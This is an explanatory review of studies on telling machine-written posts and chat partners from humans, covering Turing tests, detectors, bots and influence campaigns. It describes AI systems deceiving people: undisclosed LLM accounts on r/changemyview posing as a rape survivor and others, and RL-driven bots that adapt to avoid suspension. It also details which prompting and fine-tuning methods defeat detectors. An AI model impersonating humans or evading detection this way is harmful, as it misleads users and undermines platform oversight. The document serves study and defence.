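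Grouping posts by topic and time can make a campaign easier to detect because it makes up a larger share of a narrow group. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of human posts and catches 70% of machine posts, and a campaign adds 10 posts. Among 1,000 human posts, the detector wrongly flags about 20, give or take 4, so the campaign's 7 extra flags don't stand out. Among 100 human posts on the same topic in the same hours, it wrongly flags only about 2, so 7 extra flags do stand out.

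The calculation assumes that the detector has the same false positive rate for every topic, but Dutta and colleagues' audit suggests that this is often untrue. If the detector wrongly flags 9% of human posts on one subject, 100 such posts will produce about 9 flags, as many as the campaign produces on a subject with a 2% rate. A new topic that attracts stiff or formulaic writing would therefore look like a campaign. Measuring the false positive rate on older posts about the same subject would help, but emerging topics have no older posts.

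The planted posts also came from a GPT model that was well represented in the detector's training data. When trained on text from ordinary models, Dawkins and colleagues' classifiers were close to guessing on posts from fine-tuned ones, and grouping posts can't recover a signal that the classifier doesn't pick up. A rise in flagged posts before the 2024 election is plausible, since more people were using these models by then. The text of the posts can't show whether the rise came from organised campaigns or from individual supporters asking a chatbot for help.

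## Can readers tell machine posts from human ones, and does the platform matter?

In most experiments, people who read a post without replying to it are slightly better than chance at telling whether a machine wrote it, and in some they are no better. They judge mainly from the words, much as a text detector does. They have no training examples, but they know the topic and how people usually talk where the post appeared.

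### Posts about a presidential debate

In November 2026, the journal PNAS published a test by Georgetown University researchers that covered several platforms. According to Crónica Viva's *Usuarios apenas distinguen textos políticos hechos por IA* (2026), they ran two experiments with 1,122 participants, who saw posts in pairs and picked the one that AI had probably written. The posts were 696 real ones about the 2024 US presidential debate and 1,690 that AI wrote to imitate posts of this kind. Participants were right 58.6% of the time.

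Readers did relatively well on posts from TikTok and relatively badly on posts from X. The debate was the same on every platform, so differences in subject can't explain much of that gap. One possible explanation is that models imitate political remarks on X well because their training text contains so many of them. Another is that short, formulaic posts contain little evidence of who wrote them, whichever model is used. The experiments compared finished posts, so they can't separate the two explanations. Accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the posts and with readers' personal traits, and 58.6% is an average across platforms, models and readers.

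Readers were more likely to think a human wrote a post if its tone was negative than if it was positive, and there is some basis for this. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* found that synthetic posts on X leaned towards positive emotion. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) found that misleading posts on X were more often positive when they were made with AI, though that comparison includes deepfakes and other media as well as text.

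A small calculation shows how much a reader can gain from tone alone. Suppose a share *h* of human posts is negative and a share *m* of machine posts is. A reader who always picks the more positive post of a pair as the machine's, and tosses a coin when the tones match, is right with probability

1/2 + (*h* − *m*)/2

If 60% of human posts and 40% of machine posts are negative, this reader is right 60% of the time, slightly better than the Georgetown participants. But treating negativity as a sign of a human author works only while machine posts are negative less often than human ones. If both are equally negative, the rule is no better than chance. If 80% of machine posts are negative, the reader is right only 40% of the time, which is worse than chance.

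### Were the human posts really human?

Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, reviewed the study for SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026). His main objection is that the researchers only presumed that people had written the 696 human posts. Some may have come from automated accounts or from people who used AI to write them. The researchers checked for automated accounts with Botometer, which he considers very problematic for the reasons Rauchfleisch, Kaiser and Gallwitz gave.

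The objection is correct, but how much it matters depends on how many of the posts were machine-made. Call that share *q*. A pair that includes one of them contains two machine posts, so there is no right answer and readers score a point half the time by luck. If readers are right with probability *A* on genuine pairs, their overall score is

*A*(1 − *q*) + *q*/2

*Synthetic Politics* (2025) found that about 1.4% of texts on X about the 2024 election were AI-generated. If *q* is 1.4%, readers' true accuracy would be 58.7% instead of 58.6%. Detectors miss a lot of short machine text, so the real share was probably higher, but even at 20% the corrected accuracy would be only 60.8%.

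In a worse case, the hidden machine posts were cruder than the ones the researchers generated, and readers correctly identified them but were marked wrong. If that happened every time, true accuracy would be 59.4% if machines wrote 1.4% of the collected posts, and 73% if they wrote 20%. So the objection could overturn the main result only if machines had written a large part of the collected posts and had written them badly, which seems unlikely for 2024.

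Machine posts mislabeled as human could distort the platform comparison somewhat more, because X may have had more machine posts than TikTok. But machines would have had to write two thirds of the supposedly human posts to lower a true accuracy of 65% to 55% by adding pairs with no right answer.

Botometer may also have distorted the sample in the opposite direction. It misses many bots, so it can't have cleaned the data thoroughly. Any people it wrongly removed posted in unusual ways, and dropping them would make the remaining humans look more typical and perhaps easier to recognise. It also worked only on Twitter accounts, so it couldn't screen anyone on TikTok.

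Gayo Avello also criticises how the researchers tested automatic detection. They asked a language model whether a text was human, which he calls rather naive. The criticism is fair, since classifiers trained for the purpose do far better. He also thinks the whole exercise is unnecessary to argue for automatic filters, because we filter spam for being annoying and nobody first had to prove that people can't recognise it. This argument is less convincing, because people delete spam when they recognise it, whereas a reader who mistakes a machine's political post for a neighbour's opinion has no reason to want a filter.

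### Whole threads from Reddit

A single post gives a reader little to judge by, but a longer conversation might help. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed people a real Reddit post followed by two conversations side by side, and asked which was human. One was the real Reddit discussion, and the other was written by a language model with the same number of comments and the same reply structure. The models were GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, both from 2024. They were given simple instructions to behave like Reddit users and roughly match the human word count, with no personas.

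After excluding participants who failed attention checks, Bouleimen and colleagues had 1,205 judgments from 203 people. Overall, 61% were correct, with 66% correct for GPT-4o and 56% for Llama 3. The researchers had predicted that Llama 3 would be harder to detect. They suspect that it learned from more forum conversation, and that OpenAI refined GPT-4o for use as a commercial assistant. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't confirm either because the two models differ in many ways. Dawkins and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy, from 61% to 54%, when GPT-4o had been fine-tuned on tweets.

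The researchers point out that readers were wrong in 39% of cases, above the 30% usually associated with passing the Turing test. This comparison favors the models because Turing's interrogator could ask questions for five minutes, while these participants could only read. Readers choosing between two conversations would be wrong 50% of the time if the imitation were perfect, so 39% is still some way short.

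Bouleimen and colleagues also expected longer conversations to be easier to judge, but length had no significant effect (p = 0.36). When they compared each length with single comments, only conversations of eight comments were significantly easier, and at sixteen comments readers were close to guessing. One significant result among several lengths may be chance, so the apparent peak at eight deserves little weight.

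Accuracy did not clearly improve with more comments, although sixteen comments should contain much more evidence than one if evidence adds up across posts. If a reader were right on 58% of pairs after one comment, and each further comment added independent evidence that the reader fully used, accuracy would reach about 79% at sixteen comments. A rise that large would have been hard to miss with 1,205 judgments. The comments in a thread are not independent, since one model wrote them all, but that is unlikely to account for the whole shortfall. The researchers suggest that readers get tired, or that longer conversations contain enough natural-sounding variety to hide their origin. People may also form an impression from the first few comments and skim the rest.

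An older experiment produced nearly the same figure. Bouleimen and colleagues report that participants in a study by Park and colleagues identified conversations written by GPT-3, a 2020 model, 59% of the time. The human conversations came from paid crowdworkers instead of real Reddit users. Crowdworkers probably sound less like Reddit than its regulars do, which would have made it easier for GPT-3 to pass as human.

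### What the good judges noticed

At the end, participants could write down which cues had helped them. The researchers analysed the responses of the 58 people who were right at least 80% of the time, expecting their answers to be the most reliable.

| Cue | Share of the 58 who named it |
|---|---|
| Any feature of style | 82.5% |
| Tone, such as missing sarcasm, irony or humour | 49.1% |
| Too formal or polished | 21.1% |
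| Too polite | 14% |
| Repetitive or monotonous language | 14% |
| Any feature of content | 49.1% |
| Too much agreement, too little personality | 19.3% |
| Too much explanation | 15.8% |
| No genuine opinions or personal detail | 12.3% |
| Any feature of format | 17.5% |
| Length of the replies | 14% |

The complaint about length is odd, because the models were told to match the human word counts. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that the models put less information into the same number of words, so their comments feel longer.

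The list fits what is known about how chat assistants write, but it is much weaker evidence of what makes a good judge. Participants judged about six pairs each, so a score of 80% meant getting at least five right. If all 203 had the same 61% chance on every pair, about 50 would have reached that score by luck, and the researchers found 58. Most of the "good judges" may therefore have been ordinary judges who got lucky. The researchers also didn't analyse the other participants' answers, so people who did badly may have named the same cues.

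### Why sensible rules mislead readers

A cue can be true on average and still fail, as the calculation about tone showed. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Chan and colleagues, 2024) summarises research by Jakesch and colleagues on self-presentations, texts in which people introduce themselves. Readers couldn't tell which ones a model had written. They judged by rules of thumb, which a model could exploit to write text that people perceived as "more human than human".

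If readers guessed at random, they would call human and machine texts human equally often, and no model could pass as human more often than real people do. But a reader with a fixed idea of how people sound is predictable, and a machine text can match that idea better than a real person's writing does. Real people are sometimes formal or cheerful, and some explain too much.

An early experiment with tweets shows a rule at work that has nothing to do with authorship. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, collected accurate and false tweets by real users about subjects such as vaccines, climate change and 5G, and had GPT-3 write others on the same subjects. Then 697 people labelled tweets as human or AI. On average they were right half the time. Turning the scores round to show how often participants called each kind of tweet human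 gives this pattern:

| Kind of tweet | Written by a Twitter user | Written by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 67% called human | 66% called human |
| False | 60% called human | 60% called human |

The two columns are practically identical, so whether a person or GPT-3 wrote a tweet made no real difference to the judgments. Participants do seem to have been slightly more inclined to think a person had written the accurate tweets, but this didn't help them identify the author, because both people and GPT-3 had written accurate and false tweets.

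Participants also noticed that they were struggling, and their loss of confidence was justified. They rated their ability to recognise AI text at about 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 5 before the test, and at 1.7 after it, before seeing their results. Spitale and colleagues worry that people who feel this way may stop judging information critically at all, but this is speculation, since the study didn't measure that behaviour.

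Williams and colleagues tested 13 models released from 2019 onwards in experiments with 2,340 people. The models wrote news articles, social media accounts, posts and replies for a fictional influence campaign around British elections, including false voting information for particular parts of London and invented claims about members of parliament. For almost all models released since 2022, readers failed to recognise the machine's text more than half the time. How often readers accept real human writing is a better benchmark than half, because Spitale's readers judged both machine and human tweets to be human more than 60% of the time. Two of the 13 models passed as human more often than the human writers did.

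In an experiment reported by Dolan (2026) in *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech*, readers rated a model's answers to questions from a political debate programme as more authentic and relevant than the answers real politicians had given. Politicians often dodge questions, and speech looks clumsy on the page, so the comparison favoured the model. The experiment doesn't show that readers would have mistaken the model for a politician.

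### How the design of a test changes the score

The figures so far come from different tasks, and a reader with the same skill would score differently on each. In a paired test, the reader compares two items knowing that one is the machine's, while with single items the reader has to decide how suspicious an item must seem before calling it machine-written.

The normal model used earlier for detectors can convert between accuracy on pairs and accuracy on single items. If machine items look *d* standard deviations more machine-like to a reader than human items do, the reader is right in a paired test with probability Φ(*d*/√2). When the reader judges single items, half of them machine-made, the best possible accuracy is Φ(*d*/2). The Georgetown participants' 58.6% corresponds to a *d* of 0.31, which gives at most 56% on single posts.

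| Study | Items | Task | Result | Same skill, single items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown researchers | Posts about a debate | Pick the machine post from a pair | 58.6% | 56% |
| Bouleimen and colleagues, GPT-4o | Reddit threads | Pick the human thread from a pair | 66% | 61% |
| Bouleimen and colleagues, Llama 3 | Reddit threads | Pick the human thread from a pair | 56% | 54% |
| Spitale and colleagues | Tweets | Label each tweet | About 50% | About 50% |

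The last column is the fairer one for comparing studies. It brings the results closer together, and it brings them closer to 50%.

When readers label single items, a habit of answering "human" or "AI" also changes their score. Spitale's readers called 63% of tweets human, whoever wrote them. Readers with that habit and no skill at telling the two apart would be right 60% of the time if a machine wrote a tenth of the tweets, and 40% of the time if it wrote nine tenths. Accuracy on single items therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the share of posts that came from a machine.

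Participants in these experiments had been told that some of the items were artificial, and their only task was to find them. People scrolling through a feed don't usually look for machine-generated posts, so they probably notice fewer of them, although they can also look at the poster's account, which the experiments left out.

Suppose 10% of the posts in a feed are machine-made, and a reader as skilled as the Georgetown participants suspects 30% of the human posts. That reader would also suspect about 41% of the machine posts. Only 13% of the suspected posts would then be machine-made, compared with 10% of all posts, so the reader's suspicion is very weak evidence that any particular poster is a machine.

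### Readers who do better

Some readers seem to be better than others at telling machine text from human text. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, who rated on a sliding scale whether a person or a machine had written each news article. The articles included text by six language models. Ratings of human and machine articles didn't differ reliably, either overall or for any one model, including small ones with 7 billion parameters. But people who described themselves as having relevant expertise judged more accurately (r = 0.35). Political orientation made no significant difference.

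A correlation of 0.35 means that expertise accounts for about 12% of the variation in accuracy between people, which is useful but not enough to make most self-described experts reliable. Loth and colleagues also found that accuracy fell after about 30 articles in a row, which they attribute to fatigue. The average participant judged only about two articles, so that result must depend on a small number of people who judged many.

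Readers did no better with the articles than with social media posts, even though the articles were longer. With so many judgments, a difference as large as the Georgetown result implies would almost certainly have been visible. More text didn't help readers of the Reddit threads either, and in an early test of GPT-3 that Spitale and colleagues mention, readers of articles of about 500 words were right 52% of the time. Untrained readers apparently don't use the extra evidence in a longer text.

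A reader who knows the signs of machine writing could use them, but short posts leave less room for them to appear. Suppose an expert can pick the machine's article from a pair of 600-word articles 95% of the time by noticing habits that recur throughout the text. A 40-word post has a fifteenth as many words. If the evidence accumulates evenly, the expert's advantage shrinks by a factor of √15, and they pick correctly from about 66% of pairs of posts. This calculation is idealised, and the drop could be smaller if some habits are concentrated in the opening sentence. Even so, skill on long articles is weak evidence that a moderator can judge replies, so moderators would need to be tested on replies.

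Pooling several readers' opinions can also improve accuracy. If five people each have a 58.6% chance of being right about a pair and decide independently, their majority is right 66% of the time, and a majority of 25 is right about 81% of the time. Pooling helps less when readers share the same assumptions. If all 25 believe that cheerful posts come from machines, their majority vote adds little to one reader's judgment.

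Members of the Reddit community r/RealOrAI discuss whether images and other media are genuine. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) reports that the average level of suspicion in their comments was 73.7% for AI-made items and 37.4% for real ones. That is a much clearer separation than any of the studies of written posts found, but pictures and videos offer different clues, such as garbled details, and the members are enthusiasts.

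Members of r/RealOrAI are becoming more suspicious of both AI-made and real items. Their suspicion grew by 1.6 percentage points a month for AI-made items and 1.3 points for real ones. The two trends were statistically indistinguishable, though the second was not quite significant on its own. The odds that the community would wrongly call a real item AI grew by about 16% a month, and in some months, including November 2025, average suspicion of real items came close to 50%. Members were becoming more willing to say "AI" without getting better at telling the difference. Spitale's participants tended to judge tweets as human, which protected real people from false accusations. If readers of written posts are changing in the same way as r/RealOrAI members, that protection is disappearing.

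## Does live conversation give the machine away?

People in a live conversation can test whether the other party is a machine, even by typing nonsense to see how it responds, which they can't do with a finished post. In tests with recent models, this has helped them catch machines less than one would expect.

### Five minutes with two strangers

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran a modern version of Turing's game. A judge chatted with two strangers in a split-screen messaging window, knowing that one was a person and the other a machine, and had up to five minutes to pick the person. The players were 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers, who took turns as judge and as the human stranger. A typical conversation had eight messages, none longer than 300 characters. The software delayed the machine's replies so that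 its speed wouldn't reveal it.

Some models received only basic instructions to convince the judge in a Turing test that they were human, along with the rules and some recent news. Others also received the persona of a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple fixed rules. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human, where 50% is chance.

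| Machine | Persona? | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Yes | – | – | 59% |
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | Fixed rules | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both groups, the persona raised GPT-4.5's success rate from 36% to 73%. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) found that GPT-4's success also depended on its instructions, ranging from 6% to 50%. Judges in that test accepted real people as human only 66% of the time, but GPT-4 fell short of that rate even with the best instructions.

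Jones and Bergen chose their persona after trying five sets of instructions on seven models, so their results apply to a well-chosen persona rather than a typical one. If anything, this makes the test more realistic, since an operator can also try several personas.

GPT-4.5 probably beat real people because it matched the judges' idea of how people sound, as machine-written self-presentations did. Judges also had an idea of how AI writes, and some picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or too rude to be an AI. The real people had no persona to play, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

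A success rate of 73% also means that GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from people. Judges would have split evenly if the conversations had contained no evidence of which participant was the machine, so they were responding to a real difference but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. A judge who reversed every verdict about this version of GPT-4.5 would have been right 73% of the time, but only someone who knew which role the machine was playing could have used this method.

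### Does more time help?

Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 online workers and a fixed length of 15 minutes, in which people typically exchanged 22 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Judges still picked the machine as the human more than half the time when it had a persona. They were no better at identifying it in the 15-minute conversations that had more messages.

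Longer conversations may help judges. Among online workers, ELIZA's success fell from 27% in the shorter conversations to 17% in the longer ones, so judges went from 73% right to 83% right. The normal model used earlier for combining posts predicts a similar rise, from 73% to about 84%, when conversations go from 8 messages to 22. Llama's success with the persona fell from 65% to 56%. If judges had only gathered more of the same misleading impressions, the normal model predicts that it would have risen to about 73%, so they may have used the extra time to correct some of their mistakes. Each drop is small enough to be chance, though, and different people took part in the two studies.

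The longest recent test doesn't settle whether judges can detect a machine better in an hour than in 15 minutes. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) set no time limit, and their games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They tested GPT-5.2 in Finnish and expected it to struggle, because it had probably learned from much less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. Judges sent each question to both a person and the model and saw the answers side by side. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were not counted because the judges were too unsure.

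Those games ran long but gave judges little evidence, because every participant was also answering somebody else's questions and judges asked only about five each. With 36 games, the margin of error on judges' accuracy runs from roughly 35% to 68%, so the result is compatible with judges identifying the person two times in three. It does rule out the accuracy Jones and Bergen report for earlier three-party tests, in which judges caught older models more than 90% of the time.

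In the Finnish test, unlike Jones and Bergen's, the model wrote its own persona. Segersven and Henttonen gave GPT-5.2 the same description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write instructions for itself. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that models can appear human but may not be able to work out how. GPT-5.2 apparently worked it out well enough for these judges, but the researchers also told it to make each answer about as long as the human's, which is help an impersonator wouldn't have.

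### Which questions work?

In 61% of Jones and Bergen's games, judges made small talk, asking about the stranger's day, job or other personal details, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings or experiences. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because models are trained on so many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or tried to override the machine's instructions. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better judges who would have done well with other questions.

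Judges were also unusually accurate when they cited a gap in the stranger's knowledge. People usually admit it when they have never heard of something, while a model may fail to feign ignorance.

Segersven and Henttonen sorted their 178 rounds of questions by what the judge had relied on. They scored each group as the number of right verdicts minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of rounds, so 0 is no better than chance. Language was the cue judges turned to first, and it misled them most. Those who relied on it scored −0.35 over 58 rounds, mainly because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. Judges who looked for a personal self, with memories and tastes, scored +0.14, and those who probed the known limits of language models scored +0.29, though over only 24 rounds. Without the language rounds, the overall score would have been about +0.14 instead of slightly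 below zero.

Judges may do better if they are experts in the subject of the conversation. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model knew the facts and the slang but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. The climbers knew what fear on a rock face is like and could recognise a second-hand description, while a stranger asking about love will accept nearly any sensible answer. This may be why the test seems to contradict the finding that questions about experience don't work. Knowing about AI seems to matter less. In Jones and Bergen's tests, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy.

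The students in those tests were better than the online workers at spotting every machine. They could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang, but shared local knowledge probably isn't the whole explanation, since they had the advantage with almost every kind of question. Even so, they judged GPT-4.5 with its persona to be the human, rather than their fellow student, 69% of the time.

Practice may help too. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) followed middle-school students playing a live game where they had to find the AI player. The odds of a correct identification rose by about 21% with each round, holding the number of remaining players constant, and were about 51% higher on the second day. A student who was right half the time on the first day would be right about 60% of the time on the second. Over time, the students also asked more questions that would expose an AI with no body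 or surroundings. Jones and Bergen's judges never learned whether their verdicts were right, so they had little chance to improve in this way.

The judges in all these tests knew to look for a machine. People's expectations can also make a machine easy to identify. In a persuasion experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), about 500 people chatted with an unlabelled AI, and 98% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. People taking an online survey are used to meeting chatbots there. The same polite, well-organised answers might have drawn little suspicion if they had come from an account with a name and a photo in a hobby forum.

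### Software as the judge

The transcripts of Jones and Bergen's games contained far more evidence than the judges used. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could pick the conversation with a human stranger from each of 557 pairs. The original judges had chosen correctly in 55% of the pairs. GPTZero, a commercial text detector, was right in 89% when it scored only the strangers' messages. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 78% and GPT-5.5 reached 76%, while several smaller or older models did no better than guessing.

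Telling the machine to play a persona fooled the language models in much the same way as it fooled people:

| Judge | Machine without a persona | Machine with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| People | 69% right | 40% right |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% right | 59% right |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% right | 58% right |

GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed with the persona, apparently because the statistical regularities in word choice that it looks for remained. It did poorly on ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, identifying it only 59% of the time, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified it every time. ELIZA doesn't write like a language model, so its text has few of the patterns GPTZero is designed to detect.

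GPTZero did better on the paired task than on single conversations, where it was right only 77% of the time. The conversations also came from models released before the current version of GPTZero, which may have been trained on their output. Nobody in these games used fine-tuning, which had allowed machine-generated tweets to evade GPTZero. Still, if a platform has the transcript and the impersonator has only prompted a commercial model, a detector identifies the machine much more reliably than the person in the chat does.

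Longer conversations did not consistently help any of the judges. Hager and colleagues caution that there were only a few of the longest conversations and that these may have involved different machines, so this comparison is weak.

Language models do worse at identifying machines when nobody tells them that exactly one of two strangers is a machine. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes an experiment with timed group chats in which AI judges consistently did worse than the 17 human participants. Only half of the humans' identifications were correct. One clear clue was that the AI agents usually wrote much longer messages than people did.

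*AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports on the study with the most lopsided result, in which seven chatbots recognised only three AI participants in 98 tests. If every test included an AI participant, a judge guessing at random would have caught about 49. This suggests that the chatbots had a strong habit of answering "human". Hager and colleagues' task prevents a judge from always giving that answer, because the judge must label one of the two conversations as a machine's. A chatbot working as a moderator would have a harder task, because there would be no guarantee that any machine was present.

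### Several days on the same platform

People on a social platform can watch an account for days, which no Turing test allows. In the University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us* (2024), people discussed politics with bots based on the 2023 models GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2 on a private server running Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter. The participants knew that some accounts were bots, but when asked to identify them after each of three four-day rounds, they were wrong 58% of the time.

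A tendency to answer "human", like that of Spitale's readers, could explain a score below 50%. If 70% of the accounts were bots and participants guessed "bot" at random for 30% of all accounts, they would be right 42% of the time. This matches the Notre Dame score, though the real proportions may have been different.

The choice of model made little or no difference, although the researchers had expected Llama 2 to be weaker. Of the bots' ten personas, the two that people detected least often were both organised, strategic women with political opinions. In short political posts, the persona mattered more than the model, at least among models of that generation.

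La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment with bots that changed their behaviour to avoid detection in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*. For five days, participants used a purpose-built platform with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. The bots promoted views on subjects such as a wealth tax and the safety of genetically modified food. The software controlling them learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), gaining points for winning followers and shifting opinions and losing points when an automatic detector suspended a bot. It could make a bot post, like, follow or stay inactive, but not answer a question, so participants were in contact with the bots for days without much conversation.

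Only 86 of the 225 people took an active part. Each day, they reported the accounts they suspected. Over the five days they reported 77 accounts, of which 42 (55%) were bots, about half of all the bots. Bots made up only 26% of all accounts, so a reported account was more likely than average to be a bot, and one with several reports was more likely still. Of the seven accounts with exactly four reports, six were bots. But 228 accounts received no reports, and 38 of those were bots.

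Participants didn't improve over the five days. All five reports they made on the first day were wrong, and their performance was flat from the second day on. Nobody told them whether their reports were right, which may be why, unlike the middle-school students, they didn't improve. People who liked and followed bots more often were better at detecting them, perhaps because they had looked at those accounts more closely.

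The researchers compared the participants with existing detectors trained on older bots, one of which labelled every account a bot. After training on part of the experiment's own data, the best detectors outperformed people, with F1 scores of up to 0.75 against 0.58. A platform facing a new campaign wouldn't have that labelled data at the start. People and software agreed on which accounts were bots barely more often than chance, so they made largely different mistakes, and combining their judgments worked better than using either alone.

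### Four months on r/changemyview

In all of these experiments, people knew they might meet a machine. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 comments by language models on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people invite others to argue against their opinions, without telling its members. The accounts posed as ordinary members. Some claimed identities that gave their arguments weight, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. A researcher checked each comment before posting it.

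The researchers told the moderators only after they had finished the experiment. The moderators complained to the university and made the study public in April 2025, pointing out that the community's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced legal demands against the researchers. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

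In their draft paper, the researchers reported that no member had ever raised the concern that AI had written the comments. This is weak evidence that nobody suspected it, because readers may have had doubts without voicing them. If one comment in 20 made a reader suspicious and one suspicious reader in 100 said so, 85 of the 1,700 comments would have aroused suspicion, and the chance that nobody spoke up would still be 0.99⁸⁵, or about 43%. The community also forbids members from accusing one another of arguing in bad faith, which discourages them from raising such doubts publicly. The comments did pass as ordinary contributions, since members replied to them and sometimes credited them with changing their minds.

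Reddit has account data that members can't see. Lee said the company had detected many of the fake accounts, although it didn't stop the experiment.

Members of r/changemyview could have questioned the accounts, since the forum exists for debate. But the questions most likely to expose a false identity are ones a considerate person won't ask. Few people would test whether a stranger who describes a rape is telling the truth, while a climber can ask another climber about fear far more comfortably. Refusing to answer is suspicious in a private chat but means almost nothing in a comment thread, where real people often leave questions unanswered, so an operator can skip any question that looks like a test. If an account stays for months, members who remember its earlier answers have more chances to ask again and compare.

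## Is it the model or the setting that decides?

To separate the model's influence from the setting's, an experiment must test several models in several settings with the same judge. Few studies have done this, and the largest of them used models that are small or old compared with those of late 2026. These studies still show which changes make a large difference and which make hardly any.

### Nine models on three platforms

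In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine models reply to real messages from X, Bluesky and Reddit. Each model had to answer in one sentence, as a particular user might have. The researchers then trained classifiers on equal numbers of machine and human replies and measured their accuracy on replies not used in training.

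Four of the nine were base models, which have learned only to continue text. The other five had further training, in most cases instruction tuning, which trains a model to act as a helpful assistant. Eight models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the ninth, a base model, had 70 billion.

The researchers prepared the models in five ways, each adding to the one before: a bare request for a reply, a persona, examples of the user's replies, related earlier posts by the same user, and fine-tuning. With a persona alone, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. The best preparation usually lowered its accuracy by about 10 points, and sometimes by 15 to 20, leaving it 75% to 85% accurate on the base models. Picking the most human-sounding of 20 drafts generally lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points. No combination reduced the classifier to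 guessing. An accuracy of 75% implies a total variation distance of at least 0.5 between the machine's replies and people's.

Machine-generated replies on X were the hardest to recognise, whatever the model or preparation. Base models passed as human better than assistants did. Size didn't help, since the 70-billion-parameter model did no better than much smaller ones.

The persona barely helped the models avoid detection, and for some it made detection slightly easier. In Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, by contrast, a persona doubled GPT-4.5's success. GPT-4.5 is a far stronger model and may follow a description better. A persona may also mostly affect what human judges notice, since it hardly changed GPTZero's accuracy in those tests.

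Fine-tuning made the assistants harder to detect but often made base models easier to detect. Other researchers may have found it so effective because they fine-tuned assistants. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* describes a test with one assistant, Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned on 5,000 replies from X. A classifier had to distinguish between replies from humans, the original model and the fine-tuned model. Its F1 score for English was 0.80 on the original model's replies and 0.64 on the fine-tuned model's, and the German scores fell similarly. Dawkins and colleagues, whose fine-tuned posts GPTZero detected no better than chance, also worked with assistants such as GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on ordinary posts may work largely by undoing the assistant training, which a base model never had.

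### What gave the replies away

To find out what the machine replies got wrong, Pagan and colleagues trained a second classifier on features a person can interpret, such as word counts and emojis.

| Platform | Strongest signals with a persona alone | Strongest signals after the best preparation |
|---|---|---|
| X | Hashtags, emojis, variety of words | Word length, toxicity, capital letters |
| Bluesky | Toxicity, word count, word length | Word length, variety of words, word count |
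| Reddit | Variety of words, word count, word length | Word length, variety of words, toxicity |

Toxicity is a score from software that rates how abusive a text is. With a persona alone, it was among the top signals for nearly every model on all three platforms, even where the table lists others first. Preparation mostly got rid of the wrong hashtags and emojis on X, but toxicity then became a more important signal there and on Reddit. A model can learn from a few examples how often people use hashtags, but getting the amount of anger right is harder, perhaps because it depends on what the person is replying to.

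Machines also differed from people in their use of words for positive emotion, affection and optimism on more than one platform, and on Reddit in their use of words for politics, aggression and power as well. After the best preparation, only three of the nine models still differed clearly from people on X, in seven categories of words. More differences remained on Reddit. Some of that gap comes from sample size, because there were 9,840 replies from Reddit, 5,000 from X and only 1,180 from Bluesky, and small differences reach statistical significance more easily in a larger sample.

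The replies that passed best as human were also further in meaning from what the real person had written. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the typical score fell from 0.34 for persona-only replies to 0.28 for the best-prepared ones on Bluesky, from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X. Choosing the draft closest in meaning out of 20 raised the scores to 0.51, 0.36 and 0.32, but that draft was also the most human-sounding one only 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

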